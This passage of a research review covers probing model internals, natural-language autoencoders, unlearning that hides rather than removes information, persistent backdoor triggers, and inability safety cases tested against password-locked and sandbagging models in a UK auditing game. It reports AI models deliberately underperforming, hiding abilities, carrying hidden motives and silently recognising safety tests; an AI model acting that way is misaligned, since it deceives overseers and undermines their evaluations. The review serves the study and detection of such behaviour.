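The study by Gekhman and colleagues is therefore good evidence that these models store more information about the facts than their ordinary answers reveal, but weaker evidence that no prompt could elicit the extra information. The models were also small, with seven to nine billion weights.

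### One model, two beliefs

Saying that a model "knows" or "believes" something assumes that different ways of reading it agree. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested this assumption by giving nine models evidence about a biased coin. They read each model's belief from the probability it gave to heads on the next toss, and again by asking how many heads it expected in the next hundred tosses. An ideal reasoner's two answers would imply the same probability of heads.

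A slope measures how closely each reading followed the evidence, where 1 means that it followed exactly and 0 that it ignored the evidence. When Llama 3.1 8B saw a list of 64 tosses, its next-toss probability followed the list with a slope of 0.74. When a source in the prompt stated the probability of heads, the slope was 0.01. The models' stated estimates showed the reverse pattern. In the three smallest models, they followed a list of 64 tosses with slopes of 0.02 to 0.32, but followed a stated probability with slopes of 0.5 or more. A researcher's conclusion about whether Llama had taken in the evidence would therefore depend on which reading they chose.

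Two beliefs that gave the same estimate could still respond differently to new tosses. Li and colleagues calculated how many new tosses each belief was worth. Sixty-four old tosses should be worth 64 new ones, but across the nine models they were worth between 20 and 53 when given as a list, and between 9 and 151 when given as a summary of the counts. Models with up to 397 billion weights did no better than the small ones. When a model first wrote out the counts while reasoning, the figure was between 58 and 67 for either form.

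The evidence came from the prompt, so the experiment doesn't directly test what the model stores. It does mean that "the model knows C" is incomplete unless it specifies a method for reading the answer. A probe is another such method, and there is no special reason to treat its result as the model's real opinion.

### Translating activity into text

A probe can detect only what it was trained to detect. Newer tools describe a model's activity in ordinary English, which lets researchers find content they weren't looking for. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) introduced one such tool, which uses two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, turns a list of numbers from the model's activity into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt numbers are close to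 the originals.

For one test, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive. Automated investigators with the tool identified the motive 12–15% of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% when they had only other tools. The tool's output also suggested that Claude was treating some safety tests as tests without saying so.

However, the verbalizer is itself a language model and can supply content of its own. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) distinguishes content from the input text, from the studied model's processing and from the verbalizer's processing. Only the second kind can show what the studied model stores. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the training doesn't explicitly reward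 faithful descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts that both copies start by training on summaries of the preceding text written by Claude. The verbalizer therefore begins with practice at describing what the model has just read. Barez and colleagues report that tools of this general kind often reconstruct the input and draw their conclusions from the reconstruction.

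In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Qwen3-8B had to identify a blog author's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. With almost all of the 32 prompt wordings, it did better when given descriptions of its internal activity than when given the text itself. The descriptions evidently contained useful information that the prompts had failed to elicit. But the verbalizer that wrote them started as a copy of Qwen3-8B, so it could have reconstructed parts of the text and inferred the answer itself.

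Experiments with secret words avoid this problem. Researchers fine-tune models to hint at a particular word without ever saying it, then translate their internal activity into words with a verbalizer trained only on the original model, which never learned the secret. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), three such models processed identical text and the same verbalizer gave a different reading for each, so the differences must have come from the models' weights. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) subtracts the original model's activity from the fine-tuned model's and translates the result, which revealed the secret word for most of the models. The most informative activity came before the user's message, so the user can't have supplied the word.

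These results show that text readouts can reveal what the weights store, but they don't show that any particular description is correct. Anthropic warns that the descriptions sometimes include invented details, such as a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Such an error is easy to catch by checking the text, but there is no transcript for checking a claim about a model's reasoning. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and seeks independent confirmation. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that improving, evaluating and deploying tools that inspect the activity directly becomes more urgent as models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

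### What a failed probe shows

A failed probe shows only that one kind of probe, with a given amount of training, did not extract the information at a particular layer and token. The network may still hold the information elsewhere, or in a form that a linear probe can't extract.

A probe's result can depend entirely on which layer is examined. In Qwen3-0.6B, the probe for valid conclusions scored no more than 0.60 through layer 4 but about 0.95 by layer 16. A researcher who examined only the early layers would have found almost no sign of information that the probe could detect in later ones. The usefulness of the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that a model's activity will tend to promote in later output, also depends on the layer. Barez and colleagues report that in Claude Sonnet 4.5 it is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers.

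Better methods for reading a network's activity can also reveal what earlier ones missed. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the Jacobian lens, mainly by discarding noisy measurements from its averages. The new version more reliably identified the intermediate concepts that models used in their reasoning.

A positive control can show whether a probe's failure to find something deserves any weight. Braun built a carefully corrected probe to detect whether a model had trained on the questions in a test, and found no sign of it in four well-matched comparisons. The probe also found nothing in models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions, so its failure in the four comparisons doesn't show that those models had not seen the questions or had kept no trace of them. One result looked significant at first, with a p-value of 0.0075, but the p-value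 rose to 0.0745 when Braun allowed for the uncertainty in the correction. Braun therefore leaves open whether networks carry any readable sign of familiarity.

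## Unlearning: information removed or only hidden

Developers sometimes want to remove information from a model, and someone must then check that it is gone. One reason is data protection. Laws such as the EU's GDPR and California's privacy acts entitle people to demand the deletion of their data (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, *SoK*, 2026). Other reasons are to protect copyright and to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon.

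The obvious remedy is to delete the data and train the model again from the beginning, but for a large model this costs far too much to repeat for every request. Unlearning methods are shortcuts, and the retrained model is the standard for judging them. A shortcut is exact if it gives the same model that retraining would give or, where training involves chance, the same probability of each possible model. A looser standard allows a small difference. For every set S of possible weights, it requires

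P(unlearned weights in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained weights in S) + ζ

and the same with the two probabilities swapped. If ε and ζ are both zero, the unlearning is exact. Most methods for large networks come with neither guarantee.

Deeb and Roger accept that making dangerous information very hard to reach, without removing it, could be enough for safety. They still recommend aiming for removal, because researchers have tended to overestimate how well models withstand attempts to get around their safeguards.

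### How the main methods work

Deeb and Roger tested three common kinds of unlearning on Llama 3 8B. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, adjusting the weights so that the unwanted text becomes less probable. Since this alone would soon ruin the model, developers usually combine it with ordinary training on text the model should keep. Training then minimizes

L = −L(forget) + α L(retain)

where each L on the right measures how badly the model predicts that text, and α sets how much weight to give the text worth keeping.

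The second method, RMU, trains the model so that its internal activity at certain layers moves towards a random direction when the input is about the unwanted subject, and later layers receive noise. For other subjects, it keeps the activity close to what it was.

The third method trains the model on wrong answers. One question in the experiment was when Juan Carlos I became king of Spain. The right answer was 1975, but the method trained the model on sentences giving 1971, 1973 and 1978, so that no single wrong year would replace the right one.

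All three methods train the model to behave differently, and none directly measures what is left in the weights. Training can meet its objective either by removing the information or by blocking its path to the output. Blocking may well require a smaller change to the weights.

### Why a low score can't prove removal

A network that recognizes handwritten digits has ten output units, one per digit, and picks the digit whose unit has the highest value. Deleting the unit for 3 is a crude form of unlearning. The network never answers 3 again, so its accuracy on 3s falls to zero, but every earlier layer still processes a 3 exactly as before.

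Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, turned this observation into a proof that covers every test of a network's outputs. Let h(x) be the activity in the last layer before the output when the network processes an input x. The output is then Vh(x) + b, where V and b are weights. Call the original network f, and let g be any network that passes the test, including one retrained without the data. Now build a third network that computes the activity of both g and f side by side, and give the part from f an output weight of zero:

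output = V_g h_g(x) + 0 × h_f(x) + b_g = g(x)

The third network gives the same output as g for every input. Any score that depends only on outputs is therefore the same for both, whether it measures accuracy, similarity to a retrained model or success at guessing what was in the training data. But the third network still contains everything in f's last hidden layer, and a linear probe can read it there at least as well as before. Someone with the weights could reconnect this information to the output by changing a few zeros, but no one could reach it through queries alone.

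Ordinary training would hardly ever produce such a network, so output tests are still useful despite the proof. If the model still answers questions about the erased topic, the unlearning has failed. A low score is much less informative, because hiding and removal both produce it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried 14 methods of making small networks forget one class of image. Almost all of the methods reduced accuracy on that class to 0.6% or less, and so did deleting that class's output unit.

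### Why relearning needs a baseline

Another test is to retrain the unlearned network on the erased material and measure how fast it recovers. Fast recovery may mean that the network kept the information, that the material is easy to learn, or both. To tell how much of the speed comes from easy material, researchers have to compare it with that of a network that never had the information.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues provided this negative control by training five digit networks from scratch without any 3s. They compared the networks on three measures besides accuracy:

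- Relearning is the accuracy on 3s after refitting only the last layer on all ten digits.
- Mapping back is the accuracy on 3s after a linear map translates the network's activity into that of the original network.
- The probe score, R², is the share of the difference between 3s and other digits that a linear probe can explain on new images.

| Network | Accuracy on 3s | Relearning | Mapping back | Probe score |
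|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.8% | 97.5% | 97.1% | 0.837 |
| Retrained without 3s | 0% | 95.3% | 58.6% | 0.729 |
| Output unit deleted | 0% | 97.5% | 97.1% | 0.837 |
| Gradient ascent with ordinary training on the rest | 0% | 96.8% | 93.3% | 0.819 |
| Training on random labels | 0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 0.820 |
| Removing directions from one layer | 0% | 78.6% | 18.9% | 0.384 |

The retrained networks learned 3s almost as well as the original, although no 3 had shaped their earlier layers. The features that distinguish the other digits are evidently also good enough to identify a 3. A score of 96% after refitting therefore doesn't show that a network had only hidden its knowledge of 3s, because a network that never had that knowledge can score about as high.

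Mapping back separates the networks far better. The retrained networks scored between 47% and 71%, well below 97.1%. The probe scores are closer together, but the original network's 0.837 is still above the retrained networks' range of 0.66 to 0.75. By both measures, gradient ascent and random labels left most of the information in place.

Both measures should be compared with those of a network that never trained on 3s, not with zero. Such a network still has a probe score of 0.729, because 3s look different from the digits it trained on. The method in the last row scores well below the retrained networks, so it erased more than retraining would have. Its effect also depends on which layer is probed. In one version of this edit, the probe score was 0.014 at the edited layer and 0.46 one layer later. A layer can't create information about the input, so the edit must have left some that a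 linear probe could detect only after the next layer transformed it.

Relearning is more informative when the rest of the training data contributes less to it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the original network recognized 85.1% of cats after refitting, while networks retrained without cats recognized 65.8%. Zhang and colleagues also used a retrained network as the baseline for an image classifier, and let each network recover through small changes to its weights. Networks treated with gradient ascent or with a method based on influence functions, which estimate the effect of individual training examples, differed clearly from the baseline. Only fine-tuning on the remaining data produced results similar to retraining.

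### A backdoor that came back

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also studied backdoors, because an arbitrary secret signal has less in common with the rest of the training data than a digit has with other digits. They added a trigger to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and gave all of these images the same wrong label. The trigger was a small white patch, faint noise or a slight warping of the picture. A network trained on this data behaves normally until an image contains the trigger, and then it usually gives the attacker's label.

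They assumed that a defender had found only a tenth of the altered images. When they retrained the model without those images, the attack still worked 76–100% of the time, because the model learned the trigger from the remaining ones. They then edited a single layer to remove the directions in its activity that best separate the known altered images from clean ones. After this edit, the attack worked 1.5–7.8% of the time, and accuracy on normal images hardly changed.

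They then trained the edited networks for a few steps on batches of 120 clean images and 8 altered ones. Within ten steps, the attack worked at least 91% of the time for every trigger. But training on these batches also teaches the trigger, so the result needs the same kind of baseline as the digits. Networks that had not been trained on altered images before this reached attack success rates of 20% for the patch, 98% for the noise and 49% for the warp by the tenth step, so earlier steps give a fairer comparison.

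| Trigger | Success before edit | After edit | Steps of new training | Edited network | Clean network | Edited network, unfamiliar trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patch | 94.6% | 1.5% | 5 | 98% | 4% | 6% |
| Noise | 99.9% | 7.8% | 1 | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| Warp | 77.1% | 5.5% | 5 | 66% | 8% | 11% |

The last column rules out another explanation, that the edit made the networks quick to learn any trigger. When the researchers taught the edited networks a different trigger of the same kind, the networks learned it about as slowly as a clean network would. Some trace of the old triggers must therefore remain in the weights.

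Slow relearning can also be misleading, because the network may still store the trigger. Another method, a simplified version of SalUn, trains the network to give random labels to the altered images by adjusting the weights most involved in processing them. It reduced attack success to 1.4% or less. After five steps of new training, the attack with the noise trigger succeeded only 50% of the time, compared with 88% for a clean network. But when the researchers refitted only the last layer, the attack worked 99.9% of the time with the noise and 79% with the warp, compared with 58% and 2% for clean networks. The trigger was still present in the internal activity, and SalUn had apparently made it harder for ordinary training to reach.

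### Retraining on facts that can't give each other away

Training a second language model from scratch without the erased data usually takes too much compute. Deeb and Roger avoided this by using facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years in which unrelated events happened. After applying unlearning to all 785 facts, they fine-tuned the model on 628 of them and tested it on the other 157. If the model had only learned to hide such facts in general, fine-tuning it to answer some of them should also lead it to answer the rest.

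The model unlearned the facts as plain sentences, but the fine-tuning and the test used multiple-choice questions, so relearning the wording of the erased sentences can't explain the recovery.

For facts learned in pretraining, all three methods failed the test. The headline figure of 88% is the lowest ratio of an unlearned model's accuracy to the original's, after the same fine-tuning on both. It slightly overstates the recovery, because a model can get one answer in four right by guessing. If the original scored 60%, a model that guessed every answer would have a recovery rate of 42%. A rate of 88% would then mean that the unlearned model had recovered about 79% of the original's advantage over guessing. Stronger unlearning didn't prevent recovery either. With RMU, accuracy on the erased years stayed high after retraining even when the unlearning was strong enough to cut accuracy on other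 material to 25%.

As a negative control, Deeb and Roger applied the same fine-tuning to a model that had never seen their invented names and birth years. Its best score on the birth years left out of the fine-tuning was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Picking the best of several training runs could account for the difference, so the procedure taught the model almost nothing about birth years it hadn't seen.

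The control covers only the invented birthdays, and real facts are harder to isolate. A model that had lost the year of Juan Carlos's accession might deduce it from the year of Franco's death, which its weights would still contain. Some of the recovery would then be deduction, which shouldn't count against the unlearning method if it had removed the targeted fact. But a developer who wanted the information gone would still have reason to worry.

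Deeb and Roger also ran a positive control, which is unusual in this field. They taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then had it unlearn some of them by training only the second half. The facts had to still be there, because the unlearning didn't change the layers that had learned them. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the others to 83%. The procedure can therefore find facts that are hidden one by one, though it might miss them if each fact were blocked in a different place in the model.

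The positive control gives some weight to the cases in which retraining failed. When a model had learned the birthdays by ordinary fine-tuning, RMU again only hid them. But after gradient ascent or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%, which is little better than guessing if the original model answered nearly every question correctly. These two methods may therefore have removed the facts. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse, so tests that first teach a model new facts may make an unlearning method look better than it is. Small flaws in the data can also change the result. In an earlier draft, a few of the invented names appeared twice with different birth years, and retraining seemed to recover the facts until Deeb and Roger removed the duplicates.

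### Why unrelated training brings facts back

Further training can also restore erased facts unintentionally. According to an earlier benchmark, BLUR, this happens mostly when the new training data is about the same topic as the erased facts. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong et al., 2026) found that BLUR had compared datasets of different sizes, so some models had trained for more steps than others. When the number of steps was equal, related topics lost most of their advantage. After a model had unlearned *Harry Potter*, training it on the meaningless filler text "Lorem ipsum" restored its old answers about as well as training it on descriptions of the characters.

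Yoon and her co-authors suspected that sentence structure mattered more. They used a model that had learned about 200 invented authors and made it unlearn ten of them. The test asked for an author's full name, given details such as a date and place of birth. They then trained one group of models on other questions about the same authors, and another on questions with the same wording as the test but about different authors. When the unlearning had used 50 steps of gradient ascent, the first group recovered none of the erased names, while the second began to give them after a few updates.

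This is striking because the first group's training data contained the names. One sentence said that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, and the test asked who was born there, a reversal that models often fail to make. The second group's data contained none of the erased names, and nobody could guess such a name, so any that the model produced must have come from its weights.

Yoon and colleagues explain the result by dividing each answer into a template, such as "The full name of the author is", and the name itself. Every answer used much the same template, so gradient ascent suppressed the template more than the names. Training on other authors restored the template, and the names came back with it. When the researchers had GPT-4o reword the questions in many ways before unlearning, the names did not return after 50 steps, and the model kept more of its other abilities.

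In a very small network, researchers can check directly whether information remains after unlearning. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks to recognize logical clauses, each true when a particular set of inputs is on. The weights show which inputs belong to which clause. The researchers erased one clause from each network and then trained the network only on the other clauses.

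After gradient ascent, the weights that encoded the erased clause pointed in almost exactly the same direction as before. Training on unrelated clauses restored the erased one in 46% of runs, and in 83% when the erasure method was instead to subtract the weight changes that learning the clause would cause. The weights moved back almost exactly along the line on which the erasure had moved them, rather than drifting until the clause happened to work again. This is apparently because the clauses share features, so restoring one helps to restore the rest.

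The third method was distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate the old one on everything except the erased clause. The new network's weights didn't resemble the original encoding, and unrelated training never restored the clause. But the clause also didn't return within 60 rounds of training on all the clauses together, including the erased one. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the new encoding had little room for another clause. If so, the network's resistance to relearning partly reflects how full it was, not only what it lacked.

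### Methods that resist recovery

Large language models are too complicated to inspect in this way, but their activity gives a similar picture. It varies much more along some directions than others. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, found that unlearning mostly changes the activity along the few directions where it varies most, and that retraining often reverses more than 90% of those changes. Under simplifying assumptions, they derive

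share recovered ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ² T)

where σ² is the variance along a direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If retraining has undone 90% of the change along one direction, it has undone only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Unlearning should therefore last longer if it concentrates on directions with little variance.

They tested this idea with Deeb and Roger's procedure and questions about cyberattacks. The base methods were RMU and MLP Breaking, which makes part of each layer's output unrelated to what it was before. They added their own technique, MCU, to these methods. MCU ignores the high-variance directions when measuring how much the activity has changed. They also tried an older technique, CIR, which removes such directions from the weight updates.

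| Method | After unlearning | After retraining on other facts | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 60.4% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

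The best combination leaves the model scoring only a few points above guessing after retraining, and barely reduces its general knowledge. But most of the improvement comes from CIR, and MCU helps little without it. Both follow the same principle, so the results still support the variance explanation.

A score of 31.6% doesn't show that the information is gone. Xiao and colleagues designed their method to withstand retraining, so retraining is a less sensitive test of it than of RMU. In the backdoor experiments, SalUn made networks slow to relearn a trigger even though it was still easy to read from their activity.

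### Models that never saw the data

The best comparison for an unlearned language model is a model trained from the start on data with the subject filtered out. *Deep Ignorance*, the study of biology knowledge by O'Brien and colleagues, provides such models, which serve the same purpose as the digit networks that were never trained on a 3. The unrelated training that revived suppressed knowledge had no such effect on them.

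O'Brien and colleagues also trained their models directly on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models treated only after pretraining. Filtered models therefore need more training to learn the subject, but they can still learn it. They can also use the information when it is in the prompt.

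Filtering the pretraining data comes close to guaranteeing that a model lacks the information, but a filter can miss relevant documents, and the model may infer some of the removed information from what remains. Filtering also suits broad subjects better than individual requests, since a developer can't pretrain a new model every time someone asks it to delete a record. Most commercial models have no counterpart trained on filtered data, so outsiders have nothing to compare them with.

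### Proving deletion by how a model was computed

Testing cannot completely rule out hidden information, but a developer can sometimes prove deletion from the way the model was built. For example, someone who has kept the sum and count behind an average can remove one number by subtracting it from the sum and reducing the count by one. Dividing the new sum by the new count gives exactly the average of the remaining numbers, so there is no need to test for traces of the deleted one.

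Bhattacharjee and colleagues built image classifiers that work in much the same way. A fixed set of 544 hand-designed filters, chosen before any training, turns each image into a list of numbers φ. The classifier's remaining weights W depend on the training images only through two sums:

G = Σ φφᵀ, B = Σ φyᵀ, W = (G + λI)⁻¹B

Here y encodes an image's label, I is the identity matrix and λ is a constant that keeps the weights from growing too large. To delete an image, one subtracts its terms from G and B and solves for W again.

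The calculation was already known. The new contribution was a way to handle later stages of training that involve choices, such as picking the best λ or having the classifier label new images for itself. Deleting one image changes W slightly, which may flip one of these labels and affect every later step. If W changes by Δ, the gap between any two scores for an image can change by at most √2 × ‖φ‖ × ‖Δ‖, so only images whose top two scores differ by less than this need rechecking. The result matched full retraining, apart from rounding errors, in all 2,400 deletion requests.

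The guarantee comes with lower accuracy. The hand-designed classifier gets about 49% of CIFAR-10 images right, compared with 92.7% for the ordinary network in the backdoor study. Using features from an existing neural network raises the classifier's accuracy to 98%, but the proof then doesn't cover the images that trained that network. SISA, a compromise for ordinary networks, trains separate models on separate parts of the data and combines their answers, so a deletion requires retraining only one of them. The researchers did not test any language models.

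An outsider must also be able to check the calculation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite earlier findings that even full access to the finished weights isn't enough to verify forgetting, so the developer would have to keep records that someone else can rerun. Exact deletion also doesn't hide what was deleted. An attacker with the classifier from before and after a single deletion could pick out the deleted image almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998.

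Exact deletion also removes only the records that someone lists, and other records may contain the same information. In a backdoor experiment with handwritten digits, researchers used exact deletion to remove the 10% of altered images that the defender knew about. The trigger, a white square, still worked 95% of the time because the other 90% of the altered images were still in the data.

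## When a failure to elicit is evidence of absence

When testers can't get a new model to do something dangerous, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network, its developer may argue that the model is safe because it is too weak to cause serious harm even if it tries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls this an inability argument.

### The argument and its weak point

*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the standard form of the argument, which runs roughly like this.

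1. Testers who are a match for real attackers have worked out how the model could cause unacceptable harm if nothing restricted it.
2. They have designed test tasks that a model must be able to do before it can cause harm in any of these ways.
3. The model fails the tasks, even after fine-tuning on them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably elicits the abilities that the tasks require.
5. Nothing that happens to the model after release will give it those abilities.
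6. So the model can't cause unacceptable harm.

Only the third premise is a test result. The first two are claims that the tests cover the danger, which is hard to establish because nobody has a complete list of harmful abilities. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) adds that the tasks must be realistic enough to predict what the model would do in actual use.

The fourth premise is a claim about sensitivity, the probability that a procedure elicits an ability when the model has it. If the premise is false, the model may have failed for some reason other than inability. One such reason is sandbagging, deliberately scoring below one's real ability. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* describes three ways to rule this out. A developer can show that the model isn't capable of sandbagging, monitor it for signs that it intends to sandbag, or fine-tune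 it on examples of the best possible performance.

### What one failed test is worth

Let p be the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability, and s the sensitivity of the test. Assume that a model without the ability never passes, which is reasonable for a long practical task but not for a multiple-choice question. The probability that a model has the ability despite failing is then

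P(ability | failure) = p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

Suppose p, the probability before testing that the network stores the information, is 20%. If the test has a sensitivity of 90%, a failure lowers the probability to about 2.4%. With a sensitivity of 30%, a failure lowers it only to about 15%. The testers would report the same failure in both cases. A developer who wanted the probability below 1% would need a test with a sensitivity of about 96%.

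Running more tests helps only if they can fail for different reasons. Suppose testers try ten prompts, each with a sensitivity of 30%. In the second row of the table, half of the models with the ability fail on every prompt, and each prompt works on 60% of the rest, so its overall sensitivity is still 30%.

| How the ten prompts are related | Probability of the ability after one failure | After ten failures |
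|---|---|---|
| Independent | 14.9% | 0.7% |
| Half of the able models hide the ability from all ten | 14.9% | 11.1% |
| All ten always fail or succeed together | 14.9% | 14.9% |

In the second row, the last nine failures together lower the probability less than the first one does. Another ninety failed prompts would hardly change it, because the only remaining models with the ability are those in which no prompt elicits it. A different kind of test, such as fine-tuning, could still detect the ability. If fine-tuning exposed it in 90% of these models, a failed fine-tuning test would lower the probability from 11.1% to about 1.2%.

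Elicitation methods seem to fail together. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper et al., 2025) tested eleven methods on 65 versions of Llama 3 8B trained to unlearn hazardous biology. Five of the methods searched for effective prompts, and six altered the model's weights or internal activity. Three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how much knowledge the methods recovered, so the results of a few methods largely predict the rest. The figure may overstate the overlap, since 64 of the 65 versions were snapshots from eight training runs.

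### Planted abilities as positive controls

Measuring sensitivity requires a positive control, which here is a model known to have an ability that it doesn't show. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to make such models by training a model to perform well when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it doesn't. The model's performance with the password proves that it still has the ability. Researchers can then try to elicit the ability without the password and compare the two results.

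In one experiment, unless it saw the password, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights wrote computer programs about as badly as a model with 1 billion weights. Greenblatt and colleagues also locked models on mathematics problems, on explaining mistakes in programs, and on multiple-choice questions. On tasks that called for long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because one letter carries much less information than a whole program.

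The method's success depended on the quality of the examples. When they came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often remained far below their hidden level of ability. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens conclusions from evaluations such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier Claude. The same problem would arise in testing for any ability that exceeds what human experts can demonstrate.

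Testers who have no good examples but can recognize a right answer can use reinforcement learning. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming but did worse in mathematics, because the locked model rarely found a right answer to reward.

Fine-tuning on one locked subject usually unlocked other subjects too, even when they had different passwords. But fine-tuning on a subject that had never been locked did little. The sensitivity of fine-tuning therefore depends on the specific procedure and on how the capability was hidden.

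### The UK auditing game

Testers of a real model don't know whether it has hidden capabilities. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, recreated this situation in a contest at the UK AI Security Institute. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging and on which tests. Two of the models were password-locked versions of Llama 3.3 70B that imitated the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The rules required a locked model to score at least ten percentage points higher with its password than without it on at least one test. The other three models did not sandbag, but the red team had given them features meant to arouse suspicion.

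The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and probe their internal activity. It then had another 80 person-hours when it could also train the models. To win, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagging model and at most 50% to each honest model.

| Model | What it was | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, before training | After training |
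|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team judged one model of five correctly in the first phase and two of five in the second, which is no better than chance. In the first phase, it called Cedar "the only model that should be deployed". Yew was Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team expected more from a model that looked that large, so it mistook Yew's ordinary errors for deliberate ones.

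A practice round had gone much better. The blue team caught one of two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused no honest models. But one of those sandbagging models had learned from written instructions to underperform, and some of its mistakes were obviously intentional. Cedar had learned to copy the outputs of a real weaker model, so its mistakes looked genuine.

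Taylor and colleagues assessed ten methods, three of them only after the game.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading the models' answers | Missed Cedar and cast suspicion on honest models |
| Prompts meant to raise scores | Often helped honest models as much as sandbagging ones |
| Having the model write the user's side of a conversation | Did not distinguish the two groups |
| Probes for deception | Flagged Cedar, failed on Oak, misfired on double negatives |
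| Probes for sandbagging (after the game) | About as useful as probes for deception |
| Adding noise to the weights (after the game) | Small, inconsistent gains |
| Sparse autoencoders, which split activity into recurring features (after the game) | Some suspicious features, but inconclusive |
| Training on one correct solution to the same test | Restored full performance in both sandbagging models |
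| Training on a different test | Worked on Cedar but not on Oak |
| Training the model not to refuse | No gains |

Prompting was especially misleading. The blue team tried sixteen system prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to underperform, in addition to the usual worked examples. Many of these prompts raised the scores of honest models, and different models responded to different prompts, so comparing each model with one known to be honest didn't help. Cedar gained less from prompting than Yew did.

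The most effective method by far was to fine-tune the suspect model repeatedly on a single transcript of a Claude model solving a problem from the test. When the blue team did this to Cedar, its performance always rose above the level that its password unlocked. The blue team ran out of time to try the method on the hacking challenges, but when the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

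Oak's password raised its score by only 13 points, so most of the gain from training wasn't hidden ability in the sense the red team intended. The training may have fixed ordinary failures that remained even with the password, or taught the model something new.

Honest models sometimes improved too, which produced false alarms. Baobab gained 10 points on a difficult science test, and the blue team continued to believe it was sandbagging. Llama 3.1 8B, which the team knew to be honest, gained 10 points on a set of reasoning puzzles. Some of these gains may be due to chance, because the team kept whichever training checkpoint scored highest on the test itself. Most models rose to nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the example.

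The blue team's mistake about Oak is the clearest case of wrongly taking a failure to elicit as evidence of absence. Before the training phase, the team thought it 75% likely that Oak was sandbagging on the hacking challenges. It then trained Oak on two other tests, saw no improvement at hacking and lowered the figure to 45%. Taken literally, that drop implies that the training would have exposed such a model about 73% of the time. Training on other tests had worked on Cedar, which sandbagged on nearly everything, but it had almost no effect on a model that sandbagged on only one test.

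The false alarms matter less for an inability argument than they did in the game. The blue team had to explain why a model scored badly, but a developer making an inability argument only needs to know how well the model can perform. If training raises an honest model's score, the developer still learns what the model can do with a little help, which is useful. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models this way before testing them for dangerous abilities, whether or not they suspect sandbagging.

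This advice isn't always practical. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out that outside testers often can't train a model, and that nobody may be able to demonstrate perfect performance on an open-ended task such as research. There is also little evidence that the training always works. The final game had two sandbagging models, both made from the same original, and two successes out of two are compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 22%.

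### Does planted concealment resemble the natural kind?

A positive control makes a failure to elicit more convincing only to the extent that it resembles the case the testers are worried about. Nobody knows what sandbagging would look like in a model that developed it without being deliberately trained to. A password lock may be easier to undo than that kind of sandbagging, because it can be a simple switch between two ways of answering. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained their models to be good at the task before locking them, which may have made the ability unusually easy to elicit.

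One experiment tested part of this with very small models that applied sequences of simple functions to numbers. Some models learned the task first and were locked later by fine-tuning, while others learned it with the lock from the start. The second group needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, though still a small number.

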